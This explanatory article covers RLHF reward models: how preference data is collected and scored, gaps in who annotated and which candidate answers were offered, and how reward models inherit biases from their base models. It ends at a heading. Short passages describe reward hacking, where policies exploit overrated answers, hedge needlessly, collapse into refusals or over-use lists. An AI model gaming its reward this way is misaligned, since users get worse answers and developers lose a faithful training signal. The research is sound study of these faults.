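# Gaps in human preference data and the biases reward models take from their base models

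## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to give another language model's answer a single score, which predicts how much people would like the answer. Developers train the reward model on human preference data, which records which of two answers to the same prompt a person marked as better. They then use its scores in place of human judgements to train the other model, because that training requires far more judgements than anyone could pay people to make. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

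Preference data comes from particular people comparing particular answers to particular prompts. If a culture, language or specialist field is missing from the data, the comparisons do not determine how the reward model should score answers in that area, but it still scores them. Those scores then partly reflect what the underlying language model learned from its original training text. The usual historical example of training with a reward model is InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built these models, including the nationalities of the people who compared the answers.

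### From raw text to ranked answers

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

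Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. People write example answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned three sizes of its pretrained model GPT-3 (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) on about 13,000 prompts with answers its contractors had written.

For the next stage, OpenAI assembled about 33,000 prompts so that people could judge answers to them. Contractors wrote a fifth of the prompts, and the rest came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's website. For most of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. A language classifier marked about 96% of the whole dataset as English, though Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or higher. Annotators, the people a developer pays or recruits to compare answers, tagged only 1.1% of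 the reward model's training prompts as requests for a moral judgement. Requests for business copy and short stories were far more typical.

For each prompt, OpenAI then sampled between four and nine candidate answers from its own models, mostly the SFT versions. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build such data, treats this step as the one that determines which behaviours can enter training, though it gets less attention than the choice of annotators. If none of nine answers to a question about a family quarrel takes the form that a reader in Dhaka would find natural, no ranking of them can record that reader's preference for that form.

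A preference pair, or comparison, is a prompt with two answers, one of them marked as better. An annotator ranked the whole set of answers to a prompt, so each ranking contains every pair of answers in the set. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

### Who did the comparing

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened candidates on how often they agreed with its own researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. It also rated their replies to delicate prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech about. The screening probably made the data more consistent, but it also means that OpenAI chose its annotators partly because their judgments matched those of its researchers.

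Nineteen of the annotators answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The other seven nationalities, including Zimbabwean and Colombian, had about one person each. About three quarters of respondents were under 35. InstructGPT's data therefore reflects more than American taste. But the Filipino and Bangladeshi annotators judged almost entirely English prompts, followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, and took hard cases to those researchers in a shared chat room. In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences came from the annotators, from themselves and from OpenAI's customers, and they do not claim that any of these is the right source.

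InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Annotators in a separate group, which OpenAI hired to test whether its results carried over to new people, agreed on 77.3%. These rates are typical for this kind of work. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, reports 73%. Five of that project's 56 contractors supplied about half of its data. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most InstructGPT comparisons. At 73% agreement, a second annotator would have chosen the other answer in roughly one case in four, but a dataset with one label per pair does not record these disagreements.

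OpenAI told annotators labelling the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but reversed that order for its final evaluations. It also told them to generally skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, though some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak. Skipping is sensible because a guess may be worse than no label, but it leaves fewer comparisons in specialist fields, regardless of how often users ask about them.

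### Turning comparisons into a score

To get from "this one is better" to a number, developers rely on an assumption about choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model every answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their strengths. With x for the prompt, a and b for the two answers, and r for the score:

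P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores answer a at 1.2 and answer b at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69, so the model predicts that a person would choose answer a about 69% of the time.

Training adjusts the scores so that the choices which annotators actually made become as probable as possible. The quantity to be minimised, the loss, is for each pair

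loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If the annotator chose a, the loss in the example is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator chose b, it is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which was 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A pair that the model already predicts with confidence therefore hardly changes the scores.

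Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so, as Lambert notes in deriving the formula, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it for InstructGPT by shifting the scores until the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. The formula also uses a single scale for everybody. For a 69% preference for a, it gives the same two scores whether all annotators lean slightly towards a or two groups disagree firmly and one is larger.

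In practice, reward model training is short. Ouyang and colleagues found that a second pass over the data quickly made the reward model worse on comparisons outside its training set. Even one pass had this effect when they shuffled all the pairs together, because pairs from the same ranking are so similar. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once and averaging their losses.

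### What the reward model starts from

Developers build the function r from an existing language model. A language model turns a text, layer by layer, into a long list of numbers that represents it, and a last layer converts this list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, a developer replaces the last layer with a much smaller one that converts the same list into a single score. Lambert describes this as the default design, with the score usually read off at the end of the answer. The new layer starts untrained, while the layers beneath it keep what the base model learned, including its grasp of languages, its factual knowledge and whatever associations it has formed between kinds of people, opinions and tones of voice. Training on the comparisons then adjusts all the layers from this starting point.

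Compute is a rough measure of how large each training stage is. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second. For a model of the same size, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60.

The reward model and the policy (the model being trained) can start from different base models. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained one reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for policies of all three sizes, because a 175-billion-parameter version trained less stably and needed much more compute. The final reward model started from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets, mostly for what Ouyang and colleagues call historical reasons. They report similar results when starting from plain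 GPT-3 or the SFT model, though two reward models can perform equally well on average and still disagree about a particular kind of prompt. These starting models all belonged to the GPT-3 family, but a developer who downloads a finished reward model may well use it to train another company's policy. That policy then picks up biases from both its own pretraining data and the reward model's.

### Reinforcement learning against the score

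In the last stage the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The policy begins as the SFT model. A frozen copy of that starting point, the reference model, serves as an anchor, and the developer charges the policy for moving away from it. With π for the probability that the policy gives to an answer y, and π₀ for the reference model's, training maximises the average of

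r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the second term is therefore called the KL penalty. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. OpenAI used 0.02. At that setting, an answer that the policy has become ten times likelier to give than the reference model costs 0.02 × 2.3, or about 0.05 points. If the score differences are anything like the 0.8 of the worked example, this is a light charge, and the policy can move a long way before the penalty cancels the gain. (In the exact optimum, each answer's probability under the reference model grows or shrinks by a factor exponential in its score.)

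During this stage, the reward model scores the policy's answers without any human judgment. Each InstructGPT policy produced 256,000 answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, all scored this way. As training continues, the answers become less like the ones that annotators ranked. Developers can collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. OpenAI did some of this, but most of its comparisons were of answers from the SFT models.

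Reward hacking occurs when training pushes a policy towards answers that score highly but that people would not prefer. The reward model only approximates human preference, so optimisation favours answers it overrates as readily as good ones. The KL penalty is the standard safeguard. A milder fault can arise even when the reward model has learned what annotators rewarded. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because annotators rewarded humility about what one knows, as instructed, and the reward model then favoured it even on questions with plain answers.

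### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

RLHF in this form no longer dominates training as it did in 2022. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert presents it alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. A single training stage can use both kinds of reward. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, finished its training on a mixture of checkable problems and general requests, and preference reward models scored its responses to the general requests.

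DeepSeek went further with the next model and dropped conventional reward models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Rules and test cases score the tasks that are easy to check. The policy itself judges the rest using rubrics (written lists of criteria), and the developers train its judging along with its answering. They needed only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", because the model "leverages its own logic to generalize across complex tasks". It is hard to say how typical this is, because the makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish their full recipes, and the recipes that other developers publish vary a good deal. Song's survey finds a general move from human to AI judges because of cost and consistency. But Lambert observes that AI judges tend to score below trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks, so there is still a case for the older design.

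The problem of missing people and missing contrasts also applies to most of these methods. It is arguably more serious for an AI judge that works from instructions alone, since no comparisons have corrected what the judge learned in pretraining. Song collects evidence that such judges favour answers from their own model family, longer answers, and whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order or correcting for length addresses some of these biases, but a bias on a moral or cultural question has no such obvious remedy. When the policy is its own judge, as in *DeepSeek-V4*, the judge also starts with all the policy's biases, so it provides no independent check. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports lower costs and better results on hard tasks from a similar arrangement, but its experiments cover only medical questions.

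An auditor can read a rubric, so a missing criterion is easier to notice than a type of comparison missing from preference data. Often another language model writes the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model receives a question with a reference answer and produces weighted criteria under four headings, from "Essential" to "Pitfall". Other methods, reviewed in *RARE* (2026), extract criteria from the differences between preferred and rejected answers, so the criteria cover only what those pairs cover. *RARE* also warns that incomplete criteria leave room for reward hacking, much as an incomplete reward model does.

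Automatic checks avoid this difficulty for the part of an answer that they check, because whether a proof is valid does not depend on who was asked. But a check on the final result does not assess tone, choice of language or what a respectful reply would be, and most requests that depend on values have no automatic check at all. These systems also still use human annotation, although it may come from fewer people. In the model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) attributes the question-and-answer data for this phase of training to its own research team and says that a small portion may be based on user input.

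InstructGPT's prompts included a handful in Swahili, Malayalam and Tibetan. Its reward model would have scored any answer in those languages, on any subject, to as many decimal places as an English product description. This leaves open what determines the score for kinds of answers that people never compared.

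## Finding out what the preference data leaves out

Before a comparison can enter a dataset, a developer has to recruit an annotator, someone has to write a prompt, and a model or a person has to produce the answers. Each step can leave something out, so a coverage audit needs to check separately who compared the answers, what the prompts were about, and which answers people could choose between. Hiring a more varied group of annotators does not fill gaps in the answers, because annotators can only compare the answers they are shown.

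Four public datasets show how much the make-up of preference data varies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) documents a volunteer project. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta's Community Alignment, the largest of the four datasets.

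| Dataset | People | Prompts | Candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | Crowdworkers, mostly US-based; about 20 supplied some 80% of the data | English; workers chose their own topics or tried to provoke harmful answers | Two at a time, nearly all from 52-billion-parameter Anthropic models |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 volunteers | 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish; volunteers chose the topics | Mostly written by volunteers |
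| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries | 99% English; a mix of free, value-laden and controversial topics | Up to four from 21 models, then two at a time from the favourite |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | 66% not in English; some set in advance, some by annotators | Four at a time from one Llama model, mostly prompted for diverse values |

### Who compared the answers

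An auditor should count comparisons per annotator, because the number of annotators alone can mislead. Anthropic recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and on Upwork, and settled on a regular group of about 30. Suppose 20 people each supply 4% of a dataset and 100 others share the remaining fifth equally. The effective number of contributors is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, or about 31, and an auditor judging the data's variety should use that figure rather than 120.

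Even the number of annotators can be hard to establish. Zhang and colleagues say Anthropic's dataset had 115 annotators, 28 of whom made most of the comparisons. But 115 is also the number of workers who answered a demographic survey in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which covers Anthropic's work on provoking harmful answers. That project had 324 workers, about 50 of whom produced about 80% of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues' figure may therefore be the number of survey respondents.

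The next step is to check how the developer selected people. Anthropic judged its most prolific workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. It also tried Mechanical Turk's international workforce but found considerably lower quality in spot checks, and did not study this systematically. Judging people by their written English probably favours fluent native speakers, regardless of how well they judge answers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes an extreme case, DeepMind's research chatbot Sparrow. All of Sparrow's annotators lived in the United Kingdom and had English as their first language, and 81% were White.

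OpenAssistant had no such filter, but its volunteers selected themselves. In a survey of contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Only 270 people replied, about 2% of the volunteers, and the project had advertised the survey on its Discord chat server, where active members were more likely to see it. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that a few "power users" contributed a large share of the data.

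PRISM's designers tried to make their sample more representative. They used the research platform Prolific to recruit about 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matching both groups to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 country-specific studies, with quotas to balance world regions. The sample still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and every participant speaks English. PRISM remains a standard resource. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it to study personalised training and notes that few datasets have the features this work needs.

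Meta gave its recruitment vendor target distributions for age, gender, ethnicity and education, but the sample missed several of them. In India, 69% of annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. Education was the hardest to balance, so Zhang and colleagues constructed a subset of 2,215 people balanced only on age, gender and ethnicity. All the instructions were in English, and the vendor screened for some proficiency in it. The data therefore leaves out people in Brazil or India who know no English, even though two thirds of the comparisons are in other languages.

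Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of people matters by letting small groups of PRISM participants pick their favourite of the 21 models and then measuring how well the choice suited everyone else. Larger groups generally chose better. Groups of 100 White Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but their choices left non-White participants worse off. An audit of average satisfaction alone would miss this. No single model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one in the American sample had only a 45% chance of coming top when a participant saw it beside three others.

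Finally, the auditor should count how many prompts have more than one annotator. Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. Its data has a single annotator per prompt, as do PRISM and most of InstructGPT's data, so the auditor cannot tell whether people were careless or had different tastes. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. OpenAssistant also collected several rankings per prompt, but its published ranks merge them into one order, which hides the disagreement.

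### What the prompts were about

The basic tool for finding gaps in prompts is a table of topics against languages and groups of people. Kirk and colleagues use an over-representation factor, which is a group's share of the prompts on a topic divided by its share of all participants. If a group makes up 10% of participants and writes 5% of the prompts on elections, the factor is 0.5. Empty cells are the most obvious gaps. A less obvious gap is a cell with many prompts from one group and none from another, where the reward model learns only one group's taste on the topic.

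Developers can influence what people ask through their instructions. PRISM participants held two conversations on anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people in their community disagree on. Abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and gender identity came up more in the conversations about disagreement, while recipes and travel tips came up more when people had a free choice. Anthropic let its workers choose their topics, but for the harmlessness half of the data it asked them to draw out harmful answers and mark the worse one. That half therefore covers attacks on the model much better than ordinary moral questions.

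Preference data that leaves out some groups of people does not necessarily leave out the topics they would raise. After controlling for conversation type, Kirk and colleagues found that only 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region, and Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants. But most clusters of similar prompts came from about as mixed a group of participants as chance would produce. One cluster about whether God exists included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Participants who asked the same thing still differed in their ratings.

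Counts by language can also mislead. Zhang's team had a Llama model write 1,146 English prompts for Community Alignment, and professional translators put them into the other languages. The Hindi prompts in this set are therefore translations of requests that an American model wrote in English. The team also told the model to avoid physical and mental health, politics, human rights, and some other subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, which make up the rest of the data, but an auditor interested in Hindi medical questions should count the annotators' prompts separately.

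In specialist fields, a cell with many comparisons may still contain little expert judgement. Anthropic told its workers to reward honest answers but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A thousand comparisons on drug interactions from the same people would mostly show which answers looked authoritative. The auditor also needs to know how many annotators were qualified to judge the topic.

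### Which answers people could choose between

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, a religious annotator can only pick the best of them, so the dataset records a preference about tone or length rather than about religion.

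To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues used two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which put more weight on reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and are associated with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and a say in public decisions.

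The survey company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples nationally representative on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of the study's 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast. Every prompt came with four answers written by Llama 3.3, a Meta model. One was the model's default reply, and the researchers hand-picked the other three so that one sat at each pole of a value dimension and one in between. About 70% of the prompts used an Inglehart-Welzel dimension.

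A choice at the secular-rational or self-expression pole scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. People's average scores spread widely around the middle in all five countries. The countries looked much alike, and most of the variation was within them. For an auditor, the number of countries is therefore a poor measure of the range of values, at least on everyday requests.

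The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models from several companies, 20 times each. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each reply with the balanced answer. On the hand-picked answers, its labels matched the researchers' 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the corner that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. To compare these scores with people's preferences, Zhang and colleagues took the models' lowest score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

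People chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, and the main analysis leaves these choices out. This is reasonable, because the default usually resembled one of the poles and would have skewed the scale, but it removes the most typical model answer, which was often the one people liked best. It also leaves few choices to score. An American who saw about 14 relevant prompts and took the default on 61% of them would have only five or six left across both dimensions. With so few, even someone choosing at random could score far from the middle, so part of the spread between individuals may be chance.

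The finding about candidate answers does not depend on those human scores. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each model, drawing each answer independently, as is usual. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, can vary the wording without varying the values, and it did not reliably help.

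The language of the prompt made some difference. Models answering in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way as in English, though less uniformly, and some answering in Hindi moved towards traditional and survival values. In one subtle case, a small Llama model asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia stressed inclusivity and civic engagement in English, and free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

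### Why more annotators cannot supply the contrast

The 15% figure is what one would expect if each answer independently had about a 4% chance of being traditional. The chance that all four answers are something else is 0.96⁴, or about 0.85, which leaves

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15

With 10,000 prompts, about 1,500 sets would contain a traditional answer. If the developer hired ten times as many annotators to judge the same sets, it would get ten times as many labels, but annotators could still choose a traditional answer in only those 1,500 sets. With two candidates per prompt, as in Anthropic's data, the share of sets containing a traditional answer would fall to about 8%.

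Sampling more answers helps, but slowly. If each answer has a 4% chance of being traditional, it takes 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, and few annotators would read 23 replies to a request for a wedding toast. In reality the chance varies between prompts, so extra samples would mostly add traditional answers where the model already gives them occasionally, and would add few where it almost never does.

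A developer can also unintentionally narrow the range of answers that people compare. For about a third of its comparisons, Anthropic sampled several answers, most often 16, and used an earlier reward model to select the ones that workers saw. Workers never saw the answers that this reward model scored low, so the new data could not correct scores that were wrongly low. In PRISM, the model that a participant rated highest in the first turn supplied both answers in every later turn. Kirk and colleagues report that these pairs were more alike and received closer ratings.

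Zhang and colleagues address this by generating the answers together, which they call negatively-correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In the simplest version, they prompt one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The prompt names no particular values, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. When a user said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, four independent replies from GPT-4o all amounted to "Of course, what's on your mind?" When the replies were generated together, one suggested spending just five minutes on the task and another defended slowing down as worthwhile in itself.

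People can also write the missing answers, as OpenAssistant's volunteers did. In principle, the candidate answers then don't reflect any model's tendencies. But the reward model learns from human-written answers and then has to score machine-written ones. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why reinforcement learning improved their models less than it improved InstructGPT.

### Whether the missing answers matter for training

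More varied candidates would help little if a model could learn the same preferences from ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the opening prompts from PRISM, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They paired the prompts with three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. They then used GPT-4o as a judge to simulate an annotator who always prefers the more traditional answer, and repeated this for each of the other three values.

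They tried four ways of teaching the preference to two sizes of Llama. Prompt steering shows the model ten preferred answers as examples and involves no training, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on the preferred answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, with the judge supplying the reward here. The judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change. For the larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, and traditional values, the win rates were:

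| Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

Adding 20 more models made little difference, because they mostly shared the same leanings. Results for survival values were similar, and the three training methods reached win rates of 78% to 88% on the negatively correlated answers. Even self-expression values, which the models already favoured, became easier to teach. Gains for secular-rational values were smaller, with win rates of 55% to 70% after training. The original PRISM answers worked better in only one case, when the researchers used prompt steering to move the smaller Llama towards survival values.

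Differences in the KL penalty make the GRPO comparison less clean. Models trained on the independently sampled answers tended to collapse into refusals or into replying "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often used a larger penalty for them, which also limits learning. In the traditional-values test above, however, the penalty was the same for both single-model datasets, and the win rate still rose from 61.6% to 79.4%.

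None of the four methods trained a conventional reward model. DPO comes closest because it uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy's own answer probabilities instead of a separate score. It also showed some of the largest gains. A reward model would probably have the same trouble learning from pairs that hardly differ on the relevant value, but the experiment does not test this directly.

The AI judge is a smaller problem than the narrow range of values. The judge agreed with hand labels on 85.8% of test comparisons for the first dimension and 78.3% for the second, and it both labelled the training data and marked the results. The experiment therefore tests whether training can teach a model this judge's preferences. Training on independent samples mostly could not, and that finding holds even if the judge misread the values. Zhang and colleagues tested the remedy on only two dimensions,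 so they say their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence for the problem. The human survey relied on curated prompts whose answers differed clearly, and people might judge replies to their own questions by other standards. A model asked for diverse values may also produce a caricature of a traditional answer, which a traditional reader would reject.

### Checking the answers in an existing dataset

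An auditor who already has a dataset can repeat the candidate check on a sample by choosing a contrast that matters in the setting, such as religious and secular advice, labelling each answer, and counting the prompts that offer both kinds. It makes sense to ask which kind people preferred only after this count. When annotators chose secular answers 90% of the time, that is much weaker evidence of a preference if they rarely had a religious alternative.

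Some tools look for contrasts without a predefined list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break down a text's numerical representation into features that a person can describe in words. The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators expressed. In a similar analysis of six common datasets, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that five to ten simple concepts, such as whether an answer has several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the preference signal. Size is therefore a weak guide to what a dataset can teach, so *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also measures label noise and information content.

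Such tools can only find features that occur in the answers. If no answer in the dataset mentions prayer, the tools will find no feature for it, and the auditor has to learn from people that it is missing. Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot with about 200 participants in each of their five countries. Participants could describe the answer they expected if none of the available ones matched it. The researchers also asked them to write their own preferred answers to four other prompts, and sorted those answers by the values they reflected. Developers could ask annotators to describe missing answers as part of ordinary annotation work, and the replies would show which answers to offer annotators next.

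## What the training loss decides where there are no comparisons

When a reward model scores an answer that nobody compared with another, it extrapolates from the pairs it trained on, using the features its base model detects in the new text. Whether the score makes sense depends on how the base model represents the answer and which features happened to occur together in the training pairs.

### What the comparisons fix

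*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the arbitrary zero point of the scores can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. A wedding toast that scores 2 isn't necessarily a better answer than one about medication that scores 1.

Missing comparisons leave more of the reward model's scores undetermined by the loss. Suppose annotators compared two secular answers to a prompt with each other, and two religious answers with each other, but never a secular answer with a religious one. If the reward model were a lookup table with a separate entry for each answer, training would determine the difference between the scores within each pair, but raising both religious scores by ten points would not change the loss.

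A real reward model computes all its scores from shared features, so comparisons of some answers help it score answers that were never compared. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives conditions for this to work. The features must capture everything about a text that affects people's preferences, and every combination of features must have some chance of appearing in the data. The model can then predict preferences about a new text from texts with the same features. The second condition fails if, for example, language models always answer work-related questions formally, because the data then cannot show whether people would like an informal reply to one.

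### An example with two features

Suppose a reward model uses only two features:

score = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × fit with local custom

Clarity is 1 for a clear answer and 0 for an unclear one. Local fit is 1 for an answer phrased as local readers would expect and 0 for one with American phrasing. Both weights start at zero. After each comparison, training changes each weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ on that feature. If the answers in every pair differ only in clarity, the gradient on w₂, the weight on local fit, is always zero. However many of these pairs the developer collects, w₂ stays at zero, and the model predicts a tie between two equally clear answers, one local and one American. If w₂ had started at another value, training would have left it there, which is the simplest form of inherited bias.

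Now suppose that in every pair the clear answer has American phrasing and the unclear one has local phrasing. The annotators care only about clarity, and choose the clear answer 92% of the time. Since σ(2.4) ≈ 0.92, the data fix w₁ − w₂ at 2.4, but many pairs of weights satisfy this:

| w₁ | w₂ | Clear American beats unclear local (training data) | Clear American beats clear local | Clear local beats unclear American |
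|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0 | 92% | 50% | 92% |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | 92% | 77% | 50% |
| 0 | −2.4 | 92% | 92% | 8% |

All three rows fit the training data equally well. Training that starts from zero moves the two weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it ends at the middle row. The model then predicts that a local answer will lose to an equally clear American one 77% of the time, although no annotator had a view on phrasing. A system that always picks the higher-scoring answer would reject the local one every time.

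With the same weights, the model also correctly scores a clear local answer 1.2 points above an unclear one, even though the data contained no clear local answers. So when nobody has compared the answers, a reward model can have no signal, make a confident error because one feature stands in for another, or generalise correctly.

Real reward models have thousands of features. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how training on one comparison changes the score of any other answer. With h for the list of numbers by which the base model represents a prompt and answer, and η for the step size,

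change in r(new) ≈ η × P(rejected) × ⟨h(new), h(preferred) − h(rejected)⟩

P(rejected) is the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when the new answer resembles the preferred answer more than the rejected one. The base model determines this resemblance, so it determines how much each comparison affects the new answer's score.

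The formula and the two-feature example assume that the features stay fixed. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, which adds terms that depend on the network's architecture. Razin's team trained all the layers in their experiments, and the results still matched the formula's predictions.

### Scores that the data do not settle

Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that they score equally good answers differently, and that a policy can learn from these differences as though they reflected quality. So where the comparisons give no signal, something else determines the scores.

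In an older experiment at Google, Eisenstein and colleagues traced part of this to pretraining. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text that the model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same data, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they predicted which of two summaries people preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

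When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 16 newly sampled answers, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. The answer that one model picked got higher scores from models with the same pretraining seed than from models with a different one. The preference data did not determine these choices, and chance variation in pretraining helped to decide them. Base models from different companies differ in much more than their seeds, and reward models built on them also show measurable differences in values.

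One remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models so that any one model's errors count for less. Eisenstein's team used ensembles of five to choose among sampled summaries, and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original SFT model. The win rate was 90% when the five models had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when only their fine-tuning seeds differed, and 85.3% with a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model also rated ensembles above single reward models on both summaries and dialogue, but in its ratings the advantage of varied pretraining was significant only on summaries.

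When reward models with different base models disagree on a score, an auditor can take that as a warning that the data did not determine the score. Agreement is much less informative, because the models may share an error. When Eisenstein's team trained policies against the dialogue reward models, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about half for three of the five ensemble members, and for the ensemble too, since averaging could not remove the shared error. In the preference data, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. All five members had also learned from samples of the same web corpus, so they would probably share its cultural leanings.

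### Stand-in features in real preference data

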